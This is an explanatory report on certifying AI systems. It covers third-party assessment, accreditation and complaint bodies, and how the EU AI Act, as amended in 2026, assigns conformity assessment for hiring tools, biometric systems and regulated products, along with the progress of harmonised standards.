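# Certification of AI systems: independent testing, complaint bodies and lessons from product safety

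## What certification, independent testing and complaint bodies do

Certification is a written statement, by a body independent of the maker, that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. It is common in older industries. American shoppers know it from the Energy Star label on appliances, and manufacturers ask their suppliers for ISO 9001 certificates, which cover quality management. Governments have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires an assessment of certain systems before sale, and some US laws provide for outside assessors that a government licenses or designates. Such a regime needs people to examine the systems, people to vouch for the examiners, and somewhere for the public to complain when a system still does harm.

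### What outsiders cannot see

The maker of a product knows things about it that the buyer cannot check, which economists call an information asymmetry. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes how this makes it hard for buyers to pick a good supplier and, afterwards, to tell whether the supplier is keeping its promises. Both difficulties are acute with AI because the systems are complex and opaque, and most users lack the data and expertise to examine them.

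Some qualities of an AI system show up only over many uses. Cihon and colleagues call these credence attributes and give bias as an example. An applicant rejected by hiring software sees one decision, which could have come from a fair system or a biased one. Someone who collected ten thousand decisions would have a chance of telling the difference. Other qualities, which Cihon and colleagues call Potemkin attributes, can't be detected from any number of outputs because they concern what happened inside the company, such as how much testing the developer did before release. To establish how much testing took place, an assessor has to see the developer's records.

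Such access is still unusual. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of the leading developers rely on public information and public products. When a developer does open its records, it typically does so under a private contract and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They conclude that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have some interest in this conclusion. They still make a good argument against relying on transparency alone, which is that many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish only the findings.

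People affected by an AI system usually have fewer ways to protect themselves than the buyer does. A company that wants hiring software can ask for a trial, negotiate a warranty or go to a competitor. A job applicant did not choose the software and may not know that it exists.

A certificate helps only if it is accurate. An assessor can pass a system that fails the criteria (a false positive) or reject one that meets them (a false negative). Cihon and colleagues add that certification can also fail when the assessor applies the criteria faithfully but the criteria do not serve their purpose. For example, a scheme might require developers to use a particular dataset because it is demographically diverse, and then hold them back once a better one appears.

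Evidence on whether certification changes what companies do comes mostly from fields older than AI. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, found that certified companies more often had environmental practices in place, and that companies with those practices had better environmental results. These findings are correlations, and some of the difference may have existed before certification. Cihon and colleagues also cite findings that firms with higher revenues adopt standards more thoroughly because they can afford to.

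### Who assesses, and by what means

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). Its umbrella term, conformity assessment, covers any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements.

First-party assessment is a manufacturer's check of its own product, and the statement it issues afterwards is a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if a consultant does it on the manufacturer's behalf and under its control. Second-party assessment is done by someone with an interest in using the product, such as a large customer or a purchasing agency. ISO and IEC also include consumer groups and regulators who act for consumers in this category. A third party is independent of the manufacturer and has no user interest in the product.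 Independence here means freedom from the manufacturer's control or authority, and the definition does not cover who pays for the assessment. Only a third party's statement counts as certification in this vocabulary, though Cihon and colleagues use the word more loosely and speak of "self-certification", which they say creates a conflict of interest.

ILNAS's *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an overview from Luxembourg's standards and accreditation institute, generally prefers third-party assessment because the market trusts it more, but says a maker's own assessment can be enough for simple, low-risk products. It says the same of new and complex products whose makers have better skills and equipment than any outside body, provided that the assessment is done by an accredited in-house department separate from the staff who design, make and sell the product. The most advanced AI systems fit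 that description fairly well. Outsiders also know least about these systems, which is a reason not to rely on the developer's word alone, even though its skills are useful for the assessment.

Testing, inspection, auditing and certification are also easy to confuse. Testing means determining one or more characteristics by a set procedure, such as measuring how hot a kettle's handle gets. A laboratory may report the temperature without judging whether it is acceptable. An inspector examines an item and judges whether it conforms, sometimes to detailed rules and sometimes, using professional judgement, to a general requirement such as "safe to use". An auditor gathers information and evaluates it against criteria fixed beforehand. Audits often cover how an organisation works, such as who approves a design change or what happens to a customer's fault report. Certification is a formal statement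 that may draw on any of this work, and somebody has to decide whether to issue it.

In *Assessing AI*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, Bogen (2025) observes that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) interchangeably when discussing AI. Bogen suggests looking instead at how broad an assessment is and how much the developer controls it, including what the assessors may ask and whether they may publish the answers. If a law required an "audit" without defining one, a company could offer anything from a week of adversarial testing to a review of its paperwork.

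### The sequence, with an electric kettle

An electric kettle sold in Germany may carry the GS mark, short for *geprüfte Sicherheit*, or "tested safety". The mark is voluntary and is based on the German Product Safety Act. The rules for a certification programme like this one are called a scheme. They set out what the programme covers, what it requires and how assessors check that the requirements are met.

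The first step is to choose the requirements. For the GS mark, these concern safety and health. The mark does not indicate how long a product will last or how well it will perform, according to *GS Mark and Bodies*, a page from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA). BAuA's *Questions and answers about the GS mark* adds that testers check whether a product works only where its safety depends on it. A safe kettle that takes ten minutes to boil could therefore carry the mark.

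The manufacturer then applies to an assessor recognised by the German federal states' central body for safety engineering. TÜV NORD, one such assessor, asks for samples and a technical dossier, including the operating instructions. Its laboratories examine the samples and documents, and its staff visit the factory.

A reviewer then checks whether the assessor chose suitable samples, ran adequate tests and covered all the requirements. After the review, someone decides whether the kettle has passed. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide for people who design schemes, treats this decision as the defining act of the process. The certificate can cover every kettle of that type, even though the laboratory tested only some of them. This is justified only while the factory keeps making the same kettle, so the manufacturer must ensure that its products match the tested prototype.

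If the decision is favourable, TÜV NORD issues a certificate valid for at most five years. The certificate provides assurance, but ISO and IEC say it is not in itself a legal guarantee.

Surveillance follows certification. TÜV NORD, for example, checks the manufacturer's quality assurance and final product inspection every year. According to *GS-mark*, published by DGUV for Germany's statutory accident insurers, these checks are meant to ensure that only products matching the tested type reach the market. If products don't match, the assessor can suspend the certificate temporarily or withdraw it. The draft ISO/IEC guide recommends enough surveillance to counteract a manufacturer's incentives to let standards slip, but warns that the cost can determine whether anyone uses the scheme. Surveillance is the hardest part of the sequence to apply to software, because a developer can alter a system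 the day after the assessor certifies it.

### Who checks the assessor

A certificate is worth little if the assessor is incompetent or too willing to please its clients, so assessors need checking too. Accreditation is a formal finding that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. Each EU member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which is non-profit, exercises public authority and does not compete with the assessors it examines. The accreditation bodies evaluate one another through European and international associations. According to ILNAS, this mutual evaluation allows a certificate from an assessor in Luxembourg to count in other countries.

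Each layer has its own international standard:

- ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories that test and calibrate.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that audit and certify management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs its work.
- ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation bodies themselves.

People often mistake a management-system certificate for a product certificate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group based in Toronto. A management-system certificate shows that an AI company has procedures for handling risk, but it does not certify any of the company's models.

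The state gives the accreditation body its authority. Where a law requires an outside assessment, a public authority designates the assessors who may carry it out (called notified bodies in EU law). A market surveillance authority, also a public body, checks products already on sale and can order a correction or a recall. For the leading AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose adding a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

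However many layers there are, each one mainly checks that the one below is competent and follows its rules. An accreditation body can find that a laboratory measures bias consistently, but it has no special standing to decide how much bias is acceptable. The Toronto group thinks that only governments have the legitimacy to settle such questions, and that technical standards committees are the wrong place for them.

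### Why complaints need a separate body

An assessor looks for the failures that the requirements describe, under the conditions in the test plan. Customers then use the system under other conditions, sometimes on people unlike those in the test data. Bogen distinguishes between broad and narrow inquiries. Measuring a system against a defined benchmark, a narrow inquiry, is a good way to force a specific decision, such as whether a company may sell it, but open-ended exploration, a broad one, is better at finding harms that nobody foresaw. Certification tends to be narrow because the assessor needs a stated requirement to judge the system against. Complaints can add some breadth, because a woman who loses a benefit when a system confuses her with someone else can complain without knowing which requirement, if any, the system breached.

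The usual complaints procedure of a certification scheme can do little for her. In the draft ISO/IEC guide, a "complaint" concerns the work of the assessor or the accreditation body, and an "appeal" is a request to reconsider a decision. Only the provider of the certified product or the certified organisation itself can appeal. She could complain that the laboratory had been careless, but to have her benefit restored she must go to someone else, perhaps a regulator, an ombudsman or a certified dispute-settlement body. This section counts all of these as complaint bodies because they receive complaints from affected people.

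The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, examined the draft AI Act in 2021. In *AI in Europe*, it argued that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems could not always prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. It asked for a complaint or redress mechanism so that people could challenge decisions made solely by an algorithm.

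A complaint body can put individual cases right and notice when many cases have the same cause. A shared cause is hard to spot with AI. A rejected job applicant, for example, cannot tell bias from bad luck, so she may never complain, and if she does, her case proves little by itself. A complaint body has some chance of finding the pattern if it pools complaints and can demand the company's records, but almost none if it only forwards each complaint to the company. Even a well-equipped body hears mainly from people who know that a system affected them and have time to write, so a small number of complaints is weak evidence that a system is safe.

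### Early proposals for AI

By October 2019, the EESC had called for certification of AI in an opinion that passed by 198 votes to 1. In *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), the committee asked for a "robust certification system based on test procedures" and a "European trusted-AI Business Certificate" for companies that followed the rules. According to its announcement, reproduced in CDE Almería's *The EESC proposes a certification for artificial intelligence products*, an independent body, such as an agency or consortium, would test systems for bias, robustness and safety. The committee seems not to have decided whether to certify products or companies. Malta's government had launched a certification programme for AI systems by 2021.

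The Toronto group, which reported in April 2024, found that much of what certification needs already existed, but that there was too little demand, which matters because certifiers invest only when they expect customers. It urged governments to set the objectives and create demand by requiring certificates for high-risk uses and favouring certified systems in their own purchasing. Two months later, ISO/IEC's working draft *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) listed 25 properties that a scheme for AI might assess, from accuracy to verifiability. Some early readers objected that checking a system for all of them would take far too long. The drafters replied that each scheme would pick a few, and that a property would probably be removed from the list if nobody could state it as an assessable requirement.

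### Questions for any scheme

The 2025 draft guide covers most of what the designers of a scheme have to settle. Put as questions, with payment and complaints from affected people added, the list is as follows:

- What does the scheme cover: a model, a finished product, or a company's way of working?
- Which requirements apply, and who writes them?
- What evidence must the assessor gather, and may it rely on the developer's own tests?
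- Who may act as an assessor, and who checks that they are competent and impartial?
- Who pays?
- What exactly does the certificate state, and when does it expire?
- How much may the developer change before a new assessment is due?
- Who keeps watch after the certificate is issued, and how often?
- On what grounds can someone suspend or withdraw it, and who warns the public?
- Who hears a developer's appeal against a decision?
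- Where does an injured person complain, and what can that body order?

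## Which AI systems must be assessed, and by whom

A government that wants AI systems assessed has to decide which ones, since some, such as spam filters, don't need laboratory testing. It can leave a system alone, accept the developer's own declaration, require a certificate from an outside assessor, or reserve the decision for a public authority. The EU AI Act takes all four approaches and also bans a few uses outright.

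For most of the stand-alone uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, developers assess their own systems before sale. The Act requires outside assessors mainly for AI inside certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and for biometric systems, where the requirement depends on the state of Europe's technical standards.

The AI Act became law in 2024, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, combines the old and new wording in one text. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amendment itself and the legislators' reasons for it.

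### The product-safety rules behind the Act

The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, a pattern dating from 2008 that the EU uses for toys, lifts and many other goods. Laws in this framework state in general terms what a product must achieve, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the European Commission has requested it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers who follow it get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume the product is lawful on the points the standard covers. Manufacturers can use another method, but must then show for themselves that the product complies.

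The framework also contains assessment procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, and each product law specifies which of them can be used. Under Module A, the manufacturer checks its own design and production without a notified body. Under Module B, a notified body examines the design or a specimen, and another module covers production. Under Module H, a notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system, from design to final inspection. Under some laws, the choice of module depends on standards. For example, a toymaker may use Module A if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements, but otherwise needs a notified body.

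Whichever module applies, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the EU laws that require it, though people easily mistake it for a certificate. The kettle with a GS mark also carries a CE marking, which its manufacturer can affix without sending a sample to anybody. The AI Act uses the marking in the same way. A notified body's identification number follows the marking only if that body assessed the AI system.

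### What counts as high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act contains two tests, and a system that meets either one is high-risk.

The product test applies to AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The product must fall under a law listed in Annex I that requires a third-party assessment. Section A of the annex now lists 11 laws, covering products including lifts, toys, gas appliances, protective equipment and medical devices.

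The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only adds convenience, improves performance or helps with quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, the definition would probably exclude software that predicts which floor the next passenger will call from, but it would include software that checks whether the doors are clear. A third-party assessment that concerns only radio interference, with no bearing on health or safety, doesn't count either.

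Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* reports that many businesses assumed their AI would escape the high-risk rules as long as they used Module A for the product, an assumption the Commission's draft guidelines challenge. The amendment then softened the consequences by adding to Article 43 that a high-risk classification does not take away a manufacturer's choice of procedure. A toy's AI safety component could therefore be high-risk, and have to meet the AI requirements, even though the toymaker carries out its own assessment of the toy. To keep the option of self-assessment, the toymaker must also have applied harmonised standards covering all the AI requirements, or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt if suitable standards don't appear.

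The other test is a list of uses. Annex III groups them under eight headings:

1. Biometrics
2. Critical infrastructure
3. Education
4. Employment
5. Essential services and benefits
6. Law enforcement
7. Migration and border control
8. Justice and elections

The list names particular uses under each heading. Credit scoring is on it, for example, but detecting financial fraud is not.

A system on the list is still exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a human has already finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

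The provider decides whether the exception applies. It must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system, and an authority can later ask to see the reasoning. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reports that drafts came out in three sets on 19 May and were open for consultation until 23 June.

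Both tests depend on a system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single intended purpose, and Article 43 does not require anyone to assess it. Under separate rules, the Act presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it, and the developer must notify the Commission. The developer then has further duties, but the process does not lead to a certificate.

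A company that turns a chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to get it assessed. Under the amended Article 25, the chatbot's developer must then supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Large developers have reason to include such a statement in their terms, and the smaller company would then have to assess a system whose inner workings it cannot examine.

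### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 allocates the work as follows.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| All other uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

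The biometric exception covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort people by sensitive characteristics, or infer emotions. It does not cover one-to-one checks that a person is who they claim to be. The amendment introduced codes for designating notified bodies, and all three codes for stand-alone systems concern biometrics, which confirms how narrow the exception is.

Even a biometric system needs a notified body only if neither a harmonised standard nor common specifications exist, if the provider has not applied the standard in full, or if common specifications exist and the provider has not applied them. The provider must also use a notified body for any part of a standard that the Commission published with a restriction. These conditions closely resemble the ones for toys.

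As a result, finishing the standards would reduce outside scrutiny of biometric systems. This is partly reasonable, because a detailed standard leaves less to judgement, which makes a provider's own check more reliable and easier for an authority to repeat. But the rules in Article 43 for the other headings in Annex III are not based on this reasoning. The provider of a system that screens asylum applications, for example, assesses it alone whether or not a standard exists.

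For AI inside a Section A product, the manufacturer follows the product's usual procedure, with the AI requirements added. For example, if software that analyses medical scans needs a notified body under the medical device rules, the same body examines the AI requirements as part of that assessment and can demand the training data and extra tests. The manufacturer does not go through a separate AI procedure, even for a medical device that also falls under Annex III, such as one that decides which emergency patients a hospital should treat first.

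The state does some assessments itself. If police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use a biometric system that needs a notified body, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Under Article 46, such an authority can also, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, temporarily let a provider put a high-risk system into use before the normal procedure is complete. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object.

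The amendment also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of certain systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission must have notified bodies carry out these assessments, and the provider pays them. Since the AI Office has no such role for regulated products, this should in practice apply to biometric systems.

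### A hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The software is not part of a regulated product, so the product test doesn't apply. But Annex III lists AI intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates.

The exception for preparatory work does not cover the company's ranking, even if it only helps a recruiter decide, because software that scores people's suitability for a job is profiling them. A tool that only converted every CV to the same layout would be more likely to qualify for an exception, as a narrow procedural task.

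Article 43(2) then sends the company to internal control, the procedure in Annex VI. The annex is only a few sentences long and gives the company three things to do:

1. Verify that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, complies with Article 17.
2. Examine the technical documentation and judge whether the software meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
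3. Verify that the way it designed, developed and monitors the software matches the documentation.

The documentation is much longer than the annex. It has to describe the main design choices, where the training data came from, how the company tested the software, and how accurate it is for the groups of people it will be used on. An outside assessor could use all of this, but here the company both writes the documentation and decides whether it is good enough.

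If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, which must state that the company alone is responsible for it. The company must keep the declaration for ten years. It then adds a digital CE marking that users can reach through the software and enters the software in an EU database, along with a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. It can then start selling the software.

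Employers will see a CE marking without a notified body's number on the hiring system, and many may not know this means that no notified body assessed it. A market surveillance authority can ask for the provider's technical documentation at any time, but does not have to review it before employers use the system to reject applicants. A rejected applicant can complain to that authority under Article 85 and ask the employer for an explanation under Article 86.

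### A remote biometric identification system

Suppose a company sells cameras and software to a football stadium that wants to recognise people banned from matches, and national law permits this. The system compares faces in the crowd with a database, without people's active involvement, so it counts as remote biometric identification. Suppose also that no harmonised standard or common specification is available when the company is ready to sell.

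The company must now follow Annex VII. It may choose any notified body designated for this kind of system, but must declare in writing that it has not applied to another at the same time. This stops it from applying to several bodies at once and using the most favourable answer. It can still pick the body it expects to be easiest to satisfy.

The notified body first assesses the company's quality management system, then examines the software's technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the company's training, validation and testing data. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and if it finds the company's tests unsatisfactory, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

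Access to the trained model is harder to get. The notified body must first try every other reasonable way to verify conformity and find them insufficient, and then make a reasoned request. This restriction may matter little for face recognition, since an assessor can learn a lot by running the system on faces it chooses.

If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years. If it doesn't, the body must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the reason is the training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again. After certification the notified body audits the company periodically, may test the system again, and must have access to the premises where the company develops it.

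The company still signs its own declaration, this time naming the notified body and the certificate. It puts the notified body's number next to the CE marking and registers the system, and the stadium can then buy it.

If harmonised standards covered all the requirements and the company had applied them in full, it could instead choose internal control and follow the same steps as the maker of the hiring tool. If the customer were the police, a market surveillance authority would replace the notified body, and the company would register the system in a non-public part of the database.

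Police who want to identify people in a public place in real time also need a court or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use. They must get this authorisation in advance or, in an emergency, request it within 24 hours. The court or authority decides whether the particular search is necessary and proportionate. It may not be, even if the system has passed the assessment before sale, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

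### The new dates and what else changed in 2026

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products from 2 August 2027. The amendment postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the member states had expected to agree in late April, but disagreed about the products in Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied.

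The legislators delayed the rules mainly because standards, common specifications and guidance were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment. According to the recitals, which set out the reasons for the regulation, keeping to the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification. This is clearly a problem for a provider of biometric systems, because it cannot use a notified body that no country has designated. It is less clearly a problem for the provider of a hiring tool, which needs neither a notified body nor a standard to complete internal control. But that provider lacked a clear idea of how much accuracy or testing would be enough.

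Article 43 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not yet cover any systems because the rules that make a system high-risk were postponed to the new dates.

The delay also enlarges the group of systems that may never need an assessment. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. According to the recitals, one unit on the market by then is enough, so if the hiring company sells a single copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version to new customers for years. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities but has no end date for other systems. Many providers will lose it fairly soon because software changes often, but it gives them a reason to describe their changes as minor.

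Machinery moved from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which already covered vehicles, aircraft and trains. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU puts equivalent requirements into each sector's own rules instead. The legislators moved machinery to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the 2023 machinery regulation. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management and incident reporting. These have to apply by 2 August 2028. The level of protection should therefore stay about the same if the Commission finishes on time.

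The amendment made it simpler for notified bodies to apply for designation. A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment, if the product law provides for this. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once for the AI Act.

Bodies that already work under a Section A law can assess AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this power as temporary, lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the rules for AI in products begin to apply. Article 43 sets only the deadline for applying and does not specify what a body may do while its application is pending. A manufacturer of medical software would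 be wise to ask its notified body about this well before August 2028.

### The case for self-declaration, and the case against

Internal control is cheaper and faster because the provider doesn't have to pay or wait for an outside assessor. This matters most to small companies, and also while few notified bodies have AI expertise. If every system in Annex III had needed an outside certificate, a shortage of assessors could have kept sound products off the market along with bad ones. The provider also usually knows its system best, which is why ILNAS accepts a maker's own assessment for some new and complex products.

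A provider that self-declares must still follow the rules. A hiring tool has to meet the same requirements as a face recognition system. By signing the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for meeting them, and an authority that opens the file later can use the declaration as evidence.

There are good arguments for relying on manufacturers' own declarations and checks after sale when a product's faults are easy to see. If a kettle gives people electric shocks, its owners notice, and the manufacturer's false declaration soon comes to light. Bias in a hiring tool can go unnoticed for years, so checks after sale work less well and there is more reason to require an independent check beforehand.

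However, Annex VI does not require the separate, accredited department that ILNAS expects for such in-house assessments. So the engineer who built the hiring tool could also decide whether it conforms.

Providers classify their own systems, which adds to the problem because a company that wrongly claims the exception avoids even internal control. The amendment made such claims harder for outsiders to check. It removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from the information entered in the database, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A journalist or a trade union can still find out which condition the provider relied on, but not the provider's reasons for relying on it.

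Internal control is hardest to justify for systems used by police and border authorities. Annex III includes software that evaluates the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and software that helps officials examine asylum claims. Unless the system is biometric, the provider assesses it alone. The public cannot see the registration, and the people affected are often in a poor position to complain. An outside assessor would do more good here than in most cases where the Act requires one.

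The Commission can change this without a new law. Article 43(6) empowers it to move any of the other uses in Annex III to assessment by a notified body, in full or in part, unless Parliament or the member states object. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Nobody can know how well internal control works until providers have used it for a while and the authorities have examined a fair number of files and published what they found.

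## The requirements a certificate attests to

A certificate attests only that specific requirements were met. The GS mark on a kettle, for instance, covers its safety but not how fast it boils water. AI certificates are harder to interpret because "certified AI" can refer to a company's procedures, how its engineers built one product, or what that product does.

### Three objects of certification

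To certify a management system, an auditor interviews staff and samples records to see, for example, who is responsible for what and how the organisation finds and corrects mistakes. The certificate covers the organisation or part of it.

An assessor of the development process looks at how the company built one product. The assessor typically asks where the training data came from and whether the engineers tested the software on data they had not used to train it.

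To assess behaviour, someone has to run the finished system and compare the results with a requirement.

BSI, Britain's national standards body and also a certification business, divides the work in much the same way. Its slides on AI inside regulated products list an audit of the quality management system, a review of the technical documentation, and verification of the models and datasets (BSI, 2026).

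The company in the earlier example sells software for ranking job applicants. Its policy requires engineers to test every release for bias, a manager to review the results, and the company to record the decision. An auditor picks ten releases and finds a test report, a review and a signature for each, so the company rightly gets its management-system certificate.

Suppose one of those reports shows that the software shortlists 60% of qualified men and 42% of qualified women. The manager read this, judged the gap acceptable under the company's own risk criteria, and signed. The software would fail a product scheme that requires the rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men, since here it is 70%. The auditor still made no mistake, because the management requirements let the company decide how large a gap was acceptable.

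A certificate for the development process might not have caught the problem either. The engineers could have documented their data carefully and kept the test data separate, and still have trained the software on ten years of decisions by recruiters who preferred men.

Management-system certificates are still useful because a company's procedures for testing and approving changes last longer than any one version of its software. A developer may release new software every week, so an assessor who tested the March version knows little about the one on sale in June. A careful buyer would want evidence about both the procedures and the product.

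According to Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI’s AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation*, the face recognition software company Corsight obtained a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and BSI separately audited its algorithm and tested its datasets. The separate assessment suggests that the management certificate did not already cover the software.

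### How "appropriate accuracy" becomes something to test

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too vague for an engineer to test. For the hiring software, somebody must decide what counts as a correct ranking, which applicants to measure it on, and what result is good enough. The EU leaves much of this to harmonised standards, which take shape in five steps:

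1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies. The current one, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. It asks for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable".
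2. A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the drafts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes its members as experts from industry, society and academia, who apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
3. The national bodies put each draft out for comment, a stage called the enquiry. The committee revises the text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
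4. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, with an annex that matches clauses of the standard to requirements in the law.
5. A provider that follows the cited standard gets the presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it breaks the law.

The process may not produce a number. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. The standards on accuracy may not set a required level either. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, includes drafts on "evaluation methods" for computer vision and for language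 processing. Judging by their titles, these will specify how to measure accuracy, but not how much is enough. The hiring company would then have a standard way to calculate its error rate, but would still have to justify the rate it chose.

### Where the European standards stand

One standard, EN 18286, has gone through all five steps. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires providers to have. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October. Between those dates, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised the standard as "providing presumption of conformity", nearly three months too early.

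EN 18286 deals with a company as an organisation, so it does not specify how accurate the company's hiring software must be. It is also too narrow to exempt the maker of a biometric system from using a notified body. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect in claiming that it "changes everything".

The table combines the Luxembourg list, which dates from July 2026, with later information on three of the standards.

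| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry began May 2026; publication planned for March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | In development, July 2026 |
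| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

The planned dates come from the entries *AI Risk Management* and *prEN 18229-1* in the catalogue of iTeh Standards, a standards seller. Both drafts reached the enquiry about 15 months after their due date of February 2025.

CEN and CENELEC reported in September 2024 that the standards were significantly delayed. The Commission replaced its original request of May 2023 with one that set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which the standards bodies also missed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a new target of the last quarter of 2026 and asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A small group can work faster, but it represents fewer interests in the drafting.

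Outsiders may also struggle to follow the work. DIN sells the German and English draft on risk management from €173.40. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, so people can at least request the final texts from the Commission. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

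The remaining timetable is tight. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, before the planned publication of either draft, so the Commission will probably have to extend it again. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If it takes as long to cite a logging standard published at the end of May 2027, providers will have about three months to apply it before the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems start on 2 December 2027. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so any further delay will leave providers less time to apply the standards.

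ISO/IEC 42007, the international standard for designers of AI certification schemes, is also unfinished. Its 2024 working draft listed 25 properties. Portail Qualité still showed it as under development in July 2026, so existing schemes have had no common template.

### The voluntary certificates

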